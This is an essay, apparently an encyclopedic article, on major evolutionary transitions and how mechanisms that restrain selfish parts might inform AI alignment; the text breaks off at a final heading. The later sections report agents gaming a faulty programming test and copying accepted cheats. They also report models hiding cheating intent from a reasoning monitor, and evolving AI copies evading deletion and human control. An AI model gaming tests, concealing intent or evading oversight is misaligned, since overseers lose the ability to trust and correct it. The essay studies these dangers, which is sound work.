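# Major Evolutionary Transitions as a Model for AI and Its Alignment

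## What a major evolutionary transition is

Several times in the history of life, things that had reproduced on their own became parts of something larger that reproduces as a unit. Genes joined into chromosomes, cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies with a queen and sterile workers. Biologists call these events major evolutionary transitions, after *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. Much of the research since then is about why the parts of a new whole mostly don't compete with one another, even though natural selection favours whatever leaves the most offspring.

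Some writers now apply the theory to artificial intelligence. A few regard AI as the next transition. Others expect people and AI systems to merge into a single reproducing unit. Some look to the ways evolution restrains selfish parts for help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The strength of these arguments depends heavily on what counts as a transition, which biologists have disputed almost since the book came out.

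### Natural selection at several levels

A population evolves by natural selection when its members vary, they reproduce, their offspring resemble them, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring they leave. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective* (2022), describes how the geneticist Richard Lewontin concluded in 1970 that units smaller or larger than an organism can also meet these requirements.

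In a beehive, variation, reproduction and inheritance occur at several levels at once. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares these nested levels to a set of Russian dolls. Hives differ from one another. They reproduce by swarming, when the old queen flies off with a large share of the workers and leaves the nest to a daughter. The two hives resemble each other because the bees in both descend from one queen's germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs. Selection can therefore act on hives. But the bees in a hive also vary, reproduce and inherit, as do the cells inside each bee. Those cells contain chromosomes, which carry genes, and mitochondria, which supply energy and still have some DNA from the free-living bacteria they once were.

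Nested biological units are not equally free to evolve. A cell in a bee's body mostly follows the bee's programme of development. If a mutation makes the cell ignore the signal to stop dividing, its descendants multiply for a while as a tumour, harming the bee. In this case, selection among cells opposes selection among bees.

An evolutionary individual is a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so that selection can act on it as a whole. Lewontin took it for granted that such units are nested inside one another. But the earliest living things had no such units inside them, so the nesting itself needs an evolutionary explanation. Okasha sees the study of major transitions as the attempt to provide one.

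### The 1995 list

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's book has eight transitions, from the first replicating molecules to human speech.

| Before | After | Do older individuals join into a new one? |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Populations of molecules inside compartments | Yes |
| Independent genes | Chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, protein as enzyme, with a genetic code between them | Disputed |
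| Simple cells such as bacteria (prokaryotes) | Cells with a nucleus and mitochondria (eukaryotes) | Yes |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | No |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi | Yes |
| Solitary animals | Colonies with sterile castes | Yes |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No |

Information is the official common thread in the list. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, a short article in *Nature*, Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995) deny that evolution has any general tendency towards complexity, but they suggest that the lineages that did become more complex did so through a series of transitions that "involved changes in the way information is stored and transmitted". In the book, they add that in many of the cases, entities that could replicate independently before the transition can afterwards replicate only as part of a larger whole.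 These are called here the information criterion and the individuality criterion.

Chromosomes meet both. They also show why joining needs explaining, because two genes on one strand take longer to copy than either would alone, so loose genes replicate faster than the linked pair inside a primitive cell. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, summarises the book's answer: linkage is favoured when the cell needs both genes and contains few molecules. If a cell holds n loose copies of a gene and each copy goes at random to one of two daughter cells, a given daughter gets none with probability (1/2)ⁿ. That probability is one in eight with three copies but about one in a million with twenty, when linkage would make almost no difference. When the two genes share a chromosome, a daughter that gets one also gets the other, and the gain to the cell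 can outweigh the slower copying.

The genetic code greatly changed how life uses information, but cells existed before and after it, and on the usual account nothing that had lived independently became part of a larger whole. Many biologists think that early life used RNA both to store information and to do the cell's chemical work. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, explains that these two jobs conflict, because a larger chemical alphabet would have made RNA a better catalyst but harder to copy accurately. The code removed this conflict by letting genes specify proteins, which can do the chemical work without having to copy themselves. Language similarly gives people a second channel of inheritance beside their genes, but they still reproduce as they did before.

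### Quarrels over the list

One objection is that the eight events do not belong together. McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, compare the list to the Great Chain of Being, the old ranking of creatures from lower to higher, "from monad to man". They argue that anyone defending a modern version of the Chain would have to name some objective property that increases at every step, which they call "theoretical unity". The 1995 list also ends with humans, and it needs the same kind of unity to be more than a record of what humans find impressive. Okasha reports a blunter version of the objection, that almost any event could be included if an author thinks it important enough.

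Several critics want to keep the idea but remove some events from the list. Herron (2020), in *What are the major transitions?*, would include all and only the events that produce a new level of individuality. This removes the genetic code and language but adds other events that biologists have tended to neglect, and the larger sample makes it easier to look for general principles. Okasha reaches nearly the same position and also drops sex. He finds the phrase "the way in which genetic information is transmitted" too unclear to use in a definition, and he thinks a general theory is more likely to succeed if its cases really are alike.

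West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, give a working definition of the narrower notion, a transition in individuality, with two conditions. First, the parts must have lost the ability to replicate except within the larger unit, which they call mutual dependence. Second, the unit must have so little internal conflict that a biologist can treat it as one organism, with a single interest in reproducing.

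Many forms of cooperation do not meet these requirements. Dictyostelid slime moulds are amoebae that can live singly for generations and gather into a stalked body only when conditions turn harsh. Cheats can also prosper among them, so they meet neither requirement. Social aphids have little internal conflict, but a queen can still breed without her soldiers. Legumes house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, but the plants can grow without them. West and colleagues count honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and the higher termites as having made the transition, but not humans.

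Szathmáry concedes some of this in his own revision, published the same year. His new list has seven entries. He combines the origin of chromosomes with that of the first cells, and adds plastids, the bodies in plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis, because their ancestors entered eukaryotic cells long after such cells first evolved. He removes sex because a mating pair, which once seemed to be a sort of higher-level unit, does not become part of anything larger or produce new mating pairs. He also divides each transition into phases in which the higher-level unit forms, persists and then evolves further.

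He still defends using both criteria, new individuals and new kinds of inheritance, calling this "a feature rather than a bug". His argument is decent. New individuals tend to need new kinds of inheritance. An animal's cells carry the same DNA, so a liver cell can produce more liver cells only if it passes on something besides the DNA sequence. Without that, a body could have no division of labour among its tissues. Okasha accepts that the two are linked in fact but still thinks the criteria are separate ideas. That seems right, because something that regularly accompanies transitions in individuality need not be part of their definition.

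Szathmáry goes further and argues that the genetic code was a merger after all. In this scenario, two lineages of early cells have codes that overlap only in part. Genes pass between them, and both codes end up in one cell. Amino acids from each code are then built into all the cell's proteins, including the enzymes that run the other code, so neither set of machinery can replicate without the other any longer. This meets the individuality criterion as literally worded. It is much less clear that a new level appears, since the cell containing the merged code already existed and the scenario explains how the code grew more than how it began.

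The information criterion can also be defended without appealing to individuals. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) interpret the central claim of the 1995 proposal as being that some changes in the structure of inheritance alter what can evolve afterwards. For example, organisms with chromosomes could evolve networks of genes that independent replicators could not. They add that a benefit to distant descendants cannot explain why a change first spread, so each transition also needs some immediate advantage, such as more reliable copying.

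The choice of definition matters for AI because a technology that changes how information is stored and passed on can meet the information criterion without any entities merging. The individuality criterion is much harder to meet, and it is the one Rainey adopts when he asks whether humans and AI could undergo a transition.

### How parts become an individual

Leo Buss gave an early account of what it takes for a group to become an individual in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987). He treated an animal's body as a population of cell lineages, any of which may mutate as it divides. A mutant lineage that got into the eggs or sperm would spread, even if it made the body worse. Buss read much of animal development as the outcome of this conflict between cell lineages and the body. Many animals, for instance, set aside their reproductive cells early in life, so a mutant lineage that later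 arises in the gut can't pass to the next generation. More generally, as Okasha puts it, selection among wholes has to "trump" selection among the parts for a group to become an individual.

Buss probably overrated the conflict. The biologist David Queller, reviewing the 1995 book, criticised Buss's "failure to do his genetic sums". Cells that descend from one fertilised egg carry almost the same genes, so a cell that gives up reproducing for the body loses very little genetically.

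Richard Michod, in *Darwinian Dynamics* (1999), described a major transition as a transfer of fitness from the parts to the whole. His favourite example is the volvocine algae, in some of which large cells reproduce while small ones beat their flagella to keep the colony afloat. In a simplified version of his reasoning, a cell's fitness is its survival v times its reproduction b, each between 0 and 1, and a colony's fitness is the average v of its cells times their average b. A cell that only swims has v = 1 and b = 0, and a cell that only reproduces has v = 0 and b = 1, so each has a fitness of zero alone. A colony with equal numbers of both has a fitness of 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. If cells that divide their effort do both jobs badly, with v and b at 0.4, each has a fitness of 0.16, and so does a colony of them. The colony of specialists is therefore fitter, although none of its members could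 survive and reproduce alone.

Michod and Aurora Nedelcu later wrote that in such a transition group fitness "becomes decoupled from the fitness of its lower-level components". Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, object that this cannot literally happen. Suppose colonies contain k cells on average and k stays stable. There are then always k times as many cells as colonies, so whenever the colonies double in number, the cells do too. The two fitnesses look different only if one measures them over different periods, or compares a cell in a colony with a cell on its own. Bourrat and colleagues would rather follow traits and the trade-offs between them. Early in a transition, a gain for the collective may reduce the cells' growth. Evolution may later break that trade-off, and they consider the break a better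 marker of a transition. Michod's arithmetic still holds, but as a point about what the specialised cells could do by themselves.

Okasha had earlier noticed that "group fitness" can mean either the average output of a group's members or the number of offspring groups. Suppose groups A and B each have ten cells. Group A's cells leave forty daughter cells, which stay together as one new group, while group B's leave thirty, which separate into three groups of ten. A has the higher average output, with four daughter cells per member to B's three, but B has more offspring groups, with three to A's one. Szathmáry notes that the two measures would rank the groups the same way if all groups were the same size, so the distinction matters mainly when group size varies.

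The appropriate measure of a group's success changes during a transition. Molecules that help their neighbours on a mineral surface form a group only in the sense that they interact, and the group has no offspring to count. Once molecules are enclosed in a protocell, the group can produce offspring by dividing. On Okasha's account, a transition begins when cooperation spreads among the parts and is complete when the success of the whole is no longer proportional to the average output of its members.

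Peter Godfrey-Smith treats individuality as a matter of degree. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he scores reproducing collectives on three scales. The first is bottleneck, the degree to which each new collective starts from one or very few parts, which leaves little variation inside it. The second is how far reproduction is confined to a germ line. The third is integration, which includes division of labour, dependence of the parts on each other, and the presence of a boundary. A mammal scores high on all three, a herd of buffalo scores low on all three, and many collectives fall in between. In *Philosophy of Biology*, he describes sea anemones that form mat-like colonies with reproductive members and "warriors" that fight neighbouring colonies. These anemones interact only locally, and the colony as a whole is loosely integrated.

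As a collective moves up these scales, its parts lose their independence as evolutionary individuals, which Godfrey-Smith calls "de-Darwinization". A skin cell still divides and mutates, but its lineage dies with the body, so selection among skin cells has no lasting effect. The process is rarely complete, since most multicellular organisms keep some reproductive cells. Okasha thinks that lichens and honeybee colonies may be only partly organisms, and that such a state can be stable rather than a stage in a transition.

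### Relatives and strangers

Queller also distinguished fraternal from egalitarian transitions, and nearly everyone in the field has adopted the distinction. In a fraternal transition, the parts are relatives of the same kind, like the cells of a body or the bees of a hive. In an egalitarian transition, the parts are unrelated and of different kinds, like the two microbes that became the eukaryotic cell.

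Relatives can form a group easily. Daughter cells only have to stay attached after division, and a larger clump may be harder to eat. Because the cells share genes, some can stop reproducing altogether and still have their genes passed on by the rest. But relatives start out alike, so, as West and colleagues point out, division of labour has to evolve after the group has formed.

In an egalitarian transition, which joins unrelated partners, one partner can already do something that the other cannot, so joining may bring a benefit from the start, but no kinship holds them together. Neither partner can leave reproduction to the other. In a lichen, which is a fungus and an alga living as one body, no fungal cell will ever give rise to an algal cell, as Szathmáry observes. Both must keep reproducing, and fairness in reproduction, ideally with both copying themselves in step, prevents conflict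 between them. Szathmáry therefore thinks that such unions cannot reach Okasha's last stage, in which the success of the whole no longer depends on how much its members reproduce. A union of humans with AI would be egalitarian, and Rainey treats it as such.

### Three questions for a proposed transition

In either kind of case, it helps to ask what reproduces, what it inherits, and what the parts can no longer do alone. In the eukaryotic example, the whole cell divides, and its daughters inherit both the genes in the nucleus and a stock of mitochondria. A mitochondrion can no longer live by itself, partly because some of the genes it would need have moved to the nucleus.

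Legumes and their bacteria meet all three criteria poorly. The plant sets seed without the bacteria, each seedling picks up new bacteria from the soil, and both partners can live apart. Language meets the inheritance criterion well but the other two poorly, which is why one list includes it and another does not.

Good answers to all three questions still don't settle how much the parts compete. *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, meets West and colleagues' condition of mutual dependence but not their condition about conflict, because far more of its female larvae develop into queens than a colony can use, and the workers kill most of these queens.

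## How selfish parts are restrained, and what this suggests for AI alignment

*Melipona* workers kill surplus queens, which is a wasteful way to settle a conflict inside a colony. About a fifth of the female larvae emerge as queens, and the colony needs almost none of the queens it has fed. Honeybees avoid this waste because the workers control which larvae become queens and rear them in special cells. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) reviews mechanisms like these at every level of life.

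Such devices restrain traits that are selfish in the sense that they increase the reproduction of the gene, cell or insect that has them and reduce that of others in the group. This definition does not involve motives.

### Selection in two groups at once

In a hypothetical example, two groups contain 100 cells each. Cooperators, which make something that benefits every cell in their group, are 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The rest are cheats. A cheat leaves 1 + 2p offspring, where p is the share of cooperators in its group, and a cooperator leaves 0.5 fewer. In the first group, cheats therefore leave 2.6 offspring each and cooperators leave 2.1. In the second, cheats leave 1.4 and cooperators leave 0.9.

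After one generation, 168 of the 220 cells in the first group are cooperators, so their share has fallen from 80% to 76%. In the second group, 18 of the 130 cells are cooperators, and their share has fallen from 20% to 14%. But across both groups, 186 of the 350 cells are cooperators, so their overall share has risen from 50% to 53%. It rose because the group with more cooperators grew faster.

In the early 1970s George Price published an equation that separates the two effects:

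w̄Δp̄ = Cov(W, p) + E(WΔp)

W is a group's average fitness, w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population, and Δ is the change over a generation. The covariance measures how far groups with more cooperators outgrow the others. The last term is the average change inside the groups, weighted by each group's growth. Here the covariance is 0.135 and the last term is −0.08. Dividing both by w̄ (1.75) gives a gain of 7.7 percentage points from differences between the groups and a loss of 4.6 points within them.

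Policing is action by the whole or by other parts that removes the gain from selfish behaviour, and it can eliminate the loss. Suppose it takes 0.5 from every cheat without harming the others. Cheats and cooperators in the same group then do equally well, and the overall share of cooperators rises to 62%. With sorting instead of policing, the same 200 cells form one group of cooperators and one of cheats, as they would if each group grew from a single cell, and the share rises to 71%.

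| | Change from differences between groups | Change within groups | Cooperators after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | +7.7 points | −4.6 points | 53% |
| Policing | +12 points | 0 | 62% |
| Pure groups | +21.4 points | 0 | 71% |

Pure groups are an extreme case of kin selection, which spreads helpful behaviour because it benefits relatives that carry the same genes. Policing can also work among unrelated individuals. In *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Frank (2003) ranks policing and similar restraints as the second major force behind cooperation, after kin selection.

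One round of sorting isn't enough, though, because mutation keeps producing new cheats, and in a group that never starts afresh they become more common every generation.

### Growing from one cell

Most animals start each generation as a single fertilised egg. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, explain that this bottleneck makes the cells of a body nearly identical and separates mutants from the rest in the next generation. A mutant cell that neglects the body may thrive among cooperative cells, but an animal that grows from it consists entirely of such mutants and does badly.

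Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, studied cheating in the mould *Neurospora crassa*. Its threads can fuse with those of neighbouring colonies, and nuclei from both then move through a shared body. The researchers kept eight lines of a strain that fuses and eight of a mutant that cannot. After 31 rounds of growth from spores, spore yield had fallen in all eight fusing lines, on average threefold, but had not changed significantly in the others. Every fusing line now contained cheats that grew poorly and made few spores alone but did well when fused with the ancestral strain. The three cheats tested had no significant advantage against a strain they could not fuse with. Both sets of lines passed through a bottleneck of single-celled spores in every round, so such a bottleneck evidently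 protects cooperation only if the groups stay separate afterwards.

Wider bottlenecks also give some protection against cheats. Brockhurst (2007), in *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms*, put bacteria through bottlenecks of a thousand to a hundred million cells and found more cheats as the bottleneck widened. But cooperation involves several traits, and a tighter bottleneck doesn't improve them all. Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, passed on either 1% or 15% of a population of social soil bacteria in each of ten cycles. The tighter bottleneck preserved the bacteria's ability to form spores together and improved their growth, but they became worse at killing prey and their spores germinated more slowly.

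Not every animal needs a regular single-celled stage. Howe and colleagues describe flatworm strains that have reproduced in laboratories for decades only by splitting and seem to function as well as sexual strains.

### Fair shares for genes and mitochondria

A bottleneck makes the cells of a body alike, but the genes inside each cell still differ from one another, and in sexual species they can compete for places in the eggs and sperm. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives both copies of a chromosome an equal chance of getting in. Frank compares this to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose fair rules because they don't know what position they will have. A chromosome that cannot improve its own odds leaves more copies only if the whole animal has more offspring.

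Some genes do improve their odds of being inherited. *Segregation Distorter*, a set of linked genes in fruit flies, kills sperm that carry a sensitive version of the partner chromosome. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) found that without suppressors, males passed it to all their offspring instead of the usual half. Yet its frequency stays below 10% in wild populations. Of 88 strains with the sensitive version of the chromosome, 74 had something that weakened the distortion. Suppression can also benefit males immediately. Males with *Segregation Distorter* left about 225 offspring each if they had one strong suppressor and 104 if they didn't. However, suppressors are common even in some populations without *Segregation Distorter*, so they may not all have evolved to counter it.

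One family of these genes, *wtf*, has lasted more than 100 million years, according to *The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted*.

Mitochondria pose a similar problem because they carry their own DNA and multiply inside the cell. A variant that gets into more offspring can spread even if it supplies less energy. In most sexual species only one parent passes on mitochondria, so mitochondria from different parents never compete in the same cell. Baker's yeast inherits them from both parents. *A positive role for yeast extrachromosomal rDNA circles?* recounts how certain defective yeast mitochondria can reach all the offspring of a cross, although cells that rely on them cannot respire. *Deletion of the sex-determining gene SXI1α enhances the spread of mitochondrial introns* reports a more direct test in another fungus, *Cryptococcus neoformans*. When researchers deleted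 the gene that ensures one-parent inheritance, selfish stretches of mitochondrial DNA spread more readily.

These results show that one-parent inheritance restrains selfish mitochondria, but it may have evolved for another reason. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* attributes it to the disadvantage of simply having different mitochondria in the same cell. Frank describes a further difficulty, which Rolf Hoekstra raised in 1987. Lineages that are kept apart eventually evolve restraint, but that takes generations, and the first host to separate them may gain nothing.

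Inheritance through one parent restrains mitochondria, but it also creates a new conflict. A plant usually passes on its mitochondria through its seeds and not its pollen, so mitochondrial genes that make plants male-sterile can spread. Ågren and colleagues describe how nuclear genes that restore male fertility then evolve.

### Policing

Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. On Frank's measure, a worker is related by 1/2 to the queen's sons and by 1/4 + 1/(2n) to another worker's sons, where n is the effective number of males the queen mated with. If she mated once, the second figure is 3/4, so workers are more closely related to each other's sons than to hers. With ten mates, it is 0.3. Selection on relatedness alone therefore favours workers that destroy each other's eggs once n is above two. Honeybee queens mate many times, and experiments by Francis Ratnieks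 and Kirk Visscher in 1989 confirmed that workers recognise and remove worker-laid eggs. Relatedness may not fully explain this, since *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* points out that biologists have tended to neglect the cost to a colony when its workers breed.

Policing removes workers' eggs, but when Frank wrote, nobody had shown that it also led workers to put more effort into the colony. Ågren and colleagues cite later comparisons across species of social bees, wasps and ants, which found that fewer workers have active ovaries where policing is more effective. Policing can still fail. In rare "anarchistic" honeybee lineages, workers lay eggs with chemical marks like the queen's. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* suggests that these marks help the eggs escape removal. Such lineages can destroy a colony.

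Frank also modelled policing that directly protects a group's output. Such policing can spread from nothing when r < 1 − c, where r is an individual's relatedness to its group, itself included, and c is the cost of policing. If c is 0.3, for example, r must be below 0.7. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing adds too little benefit to outweigh its cost.

But in the model, policing can also lead individuals to evolve more competitive effort if competing has little downside, because some of that effort now goes into evading the policing. If such a group then loses its policing, it is worse off than a group that never had any.

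Ågren and colleagues treat policing as one kind of enforcement, which they define as any action that evolves at least partly to reduce selfishness among cooperating partners. They write the selfishness that an individual experiences as y = Σβᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the selfishness of partner i and βᵢ is how much that partner's behaviour matters to the individual. Enforcement lowers y by changing βᵢ or zᵢ. For example, legumes change βᵢ by giving more nutrients to root nodules whose bacteria supply nitrogen, and cells change zᵢ by silencing mobile stretches of DNA.

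The review includes six models, ranging from early replicating molecules to flowers and their pollinators. Enforcement evolved in all six under a wide range of conditions, though high fitness costs could prevent it. In the model of early replicators, the common interest created by sharing a cell produced little cooperation by itself, but it was enough to favour enforcement, which then made cooperation possible. The review's most striking living example is the bobtail squid, which takes up new luminous bacteria every generation. The two are not inherited together, yet enforcement eliminates nearly all selfish behaviour. The review acknowledges that it can only count cases in which biologists have looked for enforcement, but the squid alone shows that cooperation does not require kinship or shared inheritance.

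### Why cancer persists

Animal cells with damaged DNA often destroy themselves before they can form a tumour. Humans have one copy of *TP53*, a gene involved in this process, and elephants have several. Elephant cells self-destruct at a much higher rate than human cells after DNA damage, and elephants die of cancer less often than people do, although they are far larger. Mice and humans also have roughly the same incidence of cancer, even though a human body has many more cell divisions that could go wrong. Frank reports Leonard Nunney's explanation that large, long-lived animals have evolved stricter controls on cell growth.

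Stricter controls leave fewer resources for other functions. Howe and colleagues note that the energy an animal uses to defend against cancer is unavailable for growth or reproduction. Selection therefore does not come close to eliminating tumours, which arise where the defences are weakest.

Cancer cells are also unusual cheats because, apart from a few cancers that spread between animals, their lineage dies with the host. They therefore cannot build up adaptations over many host generations, as *Segregation Distorter* has. Many ordinary tumours are fatal even though each one evolves from scratch.

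### From selfish parts to AI agents

The argument for borrowing these devices is that AI agents, or the components of a larger AI system, resemble selfish parts, and evolution has repeatedly made selfish parts serve a whole. Similar devices might therefore make AI agents serve the people or organisations that use them.

An agent that earns credit for passing a check may pass it in a way that damages the project, much as a cheating cell benefits at the body's expense. The resemblance is partial because a cheating agent, unlike a cheating cell, doesn't normally multiply. But its method of cheating can spread if other agents copy it or developers train later models on the results.

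Kinship doesn't carry over easily to AI either. Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, much as the cells of one body have the same genes. But identical cells all gain genetically when the body reproduces, while one copy of a model need not benefit from another's success. Copies may also have different instructions and information, so they may not share goals.

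Evolution has restrained selfish parts, but it did so by selecting among the wholes that contain them. For example, over many generations, animals with poor tumour suppression left fewer descendants. When a company deploys a group of AI agents, its safeguards have not been through this kind of selection, and if a failure is severe enough, there may be no later generation to benefit from it.

Some writers see genes' influence over brains as a possible precedent for people controlling AI that is more intelligent than they are. Genes can't think, but they build brains that can, and those brains mostly pursue food, safety and mates in ways that spread the genes. Countless animals whose brains rewarded the wrong things died without offspring, which seems discouraging, but the number of failures is by itself little evidence of how hard the problem would be for an engineer, because evolution solves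 easy and hard problems alike by trial and error. The comparison is also about a designer and its product, so it offers no reason to expect bottlenecks or policing to work on AI.

Another comparison likens superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to a tumour. Ordinary cells overcame rogue cells by forming bodies that could detect and destroy them, not by becoming rogue themselves. On this view, people should improve their institutions instead of building AI that outgrows them. That may be good advice, but the biology gives it limited support, because tumours lose in the long run largely because they die with their hosts. An AI system that could maintain its own power and computers would not have that weakness.

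Biological restraint also acts on parts that cannot plan. A honeybee lineage needs mutation and selection to acquire queen-like marks for its eggs, while an AI agent may be able to read how a check works and reason about how to pass it. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024), which is mostly about making AI more inventive through interaction among agents, says that in general "intelligent units may be more useful, but simpler units are more easily controlled". Parts do tend to become simpler in major transitions. The specialised castes of social insects, for instance, have smaller brains. A developer who followed this example and made agents safer by making them less capable would lose much of the reason for using them.

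Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues regard human institutions as an exception, because reputation, punishment and economic incentives can direct people towards common goals without making them less intelligent. Institutions seem a better model for AI agents than bodies do. But they mostly govern people of broadly similar ability, and in Frank's models the stronger members of a group do most of the policing because they give up relatively less by doing it. People who supervised AI systems more capable than themselves would be weaker members policing stronger ones.

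### Policing among AI agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested something close to policing in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade code that singled out the test's inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that cheated made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer it required.

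Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams and were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Once agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

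Rejecting cheats did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. The reviewer and the other agents were copies of the same model, which reliably caught cheats as a reviewer but often copied them in the other role. In a different experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told in a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance.

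This is weaker evidence against policing than it first appears. Worker bees remove the offending egg, whereas the reviewer left the rejected code where other agents could read it. Honest code always failed the faulty test, so the rejected code also showed them a way to pass. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop cheating from spreading. Rejection also didn't change any model's weights or how many copies of it ran, so there was no selection. Penalties during training would be closer to the biological case, but the evidence there is also worrying. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which training penalised models when a monitor found cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating and hid their intention to do so. Frank's model has a similar outcome when policing increases efforts to evade it.

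Early warnings reduced cheating much more than rejection did. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One honest agent's warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In another experiment, 20% cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did when the warning came after the cheat had been accepted in the record. Warnings also slowed the spread of cheating from a single planted cheat through networks of 256 agents. After three further rounds, 12% were cheating, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

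Restarting with a new agent also reduced cheating, much as a bottleneck restrains selfish parts. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat. Restarting from one copy cannot remove a tendency that the copy already has, as the remaining 32% illustrates.

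The choice of model could matter more than any of these measures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so policing would not have improved its behavior. Vaid cautions that rankings of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

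Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. This resembles fair meiosis more than policing, because an agent that cannot see a test cannot easily tailor its code to it.

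## Whether AI could be, or join, a new evolutionary individual

Natural selection could not act on the agents in Vaid's experiments because they left no offspring. Some biologists think AI could still take part in a major transition in one of two ways. AI systems might start to reproduce and evolve as a lineage of their own, or people and AI systems might come to depend on each other so closely that they reproduce as a unit. Either could happen without the other.

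### AI as a lineage of its own

Szathmáry himself argues that AI could be a new evolutionary individual. In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), he and two coauthors, the virus researcher Müller and the roboticist Steels, warn that AI may soon be able to evolve in Darwin's sense. Models are easy to copy because they are sets of files, and the copies can differ in their weights, in the prompts that instruct them and in the code that connects them to other software. If copies pass on these differences and some versions get copied more than others, the population meets Lewontin's requirements for evolution.

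In the breeder scenario described by Müller and colleagues, people set the criteria and control reproduction. Developers already work this way when they generate many versions of a prompt or program, test them, keep the best and vary those again. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and whatever copies itself most becomes common. The classic example is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs soon evolved, followed by others that exploited the parasites. None of these programs was intelligent, and neither is the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. This is why Müller and colleagues think that evolvable AI could be dangerous well before it matches human ability.

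Controlling such a population is hard because any imperfect control favours whatever escapes it. Suppose someone tries to delete a million copies of a self-copying program, and one copy in 10,000 has a heritable trait that helps it avoid deletion. Each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, and the survivors multiply back to a million. The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies rises fiftyfold with every sweep, so evasive copies make up 0.5% of the population after one sweep, 20% after two and 93% after three. A laxer sweep that removed 60% of the ordinary copies and half of the evasive ones would raise the ratio by only a quarter each time. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to bacteria and pests evolving resistance to antibiotics and pesticides.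 The argument assumes that some copy has the trait or acquires it in time, which is not guaranteed, since smallpox never evolved resistance to the vaccine.

Müller and colleagues think livestock breeding is a poor guide to whether people can keep control of AI, even though breeders have kept control of their animals for thousands of years. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could also help a system deceive people or escape their control. AI could also evolve faster than any animal, because it can pass on what it has learned and redesign itself instead of waiting for useful mutations.

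They therefore want humans to keep complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems. They would also treat variants of a model as genetic material and change the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. Complete control is hard to achieve, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and no developer can recall the copies. By the paper's reasoning, control that falls slightly short may be worse in the long run than it first appears.

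It isn't obvious that any of this would be a major transition. A lineage that passed on weights and code would easily meet the information criterion, because life has never had that kind of inheritance. It would not meet the individuality criterion, because no older reproducers would give up their independence to form it. Szathmáry warns of a "major transition" in which AI replaces or at least dominates humans, but neither of his lists of transitions includes one kind of individual displacing another. The paper's other name for the change, "Life 2.0", seems more apt, since the origin of life also produced reproducers where there had been none. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) is similarly cautious about current AI. AI systems are becoming more complex, and teams of agents make it less clear what a single AI is, but ordinary evolution also produces such changes on a smaller scale.

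### Tame or feral

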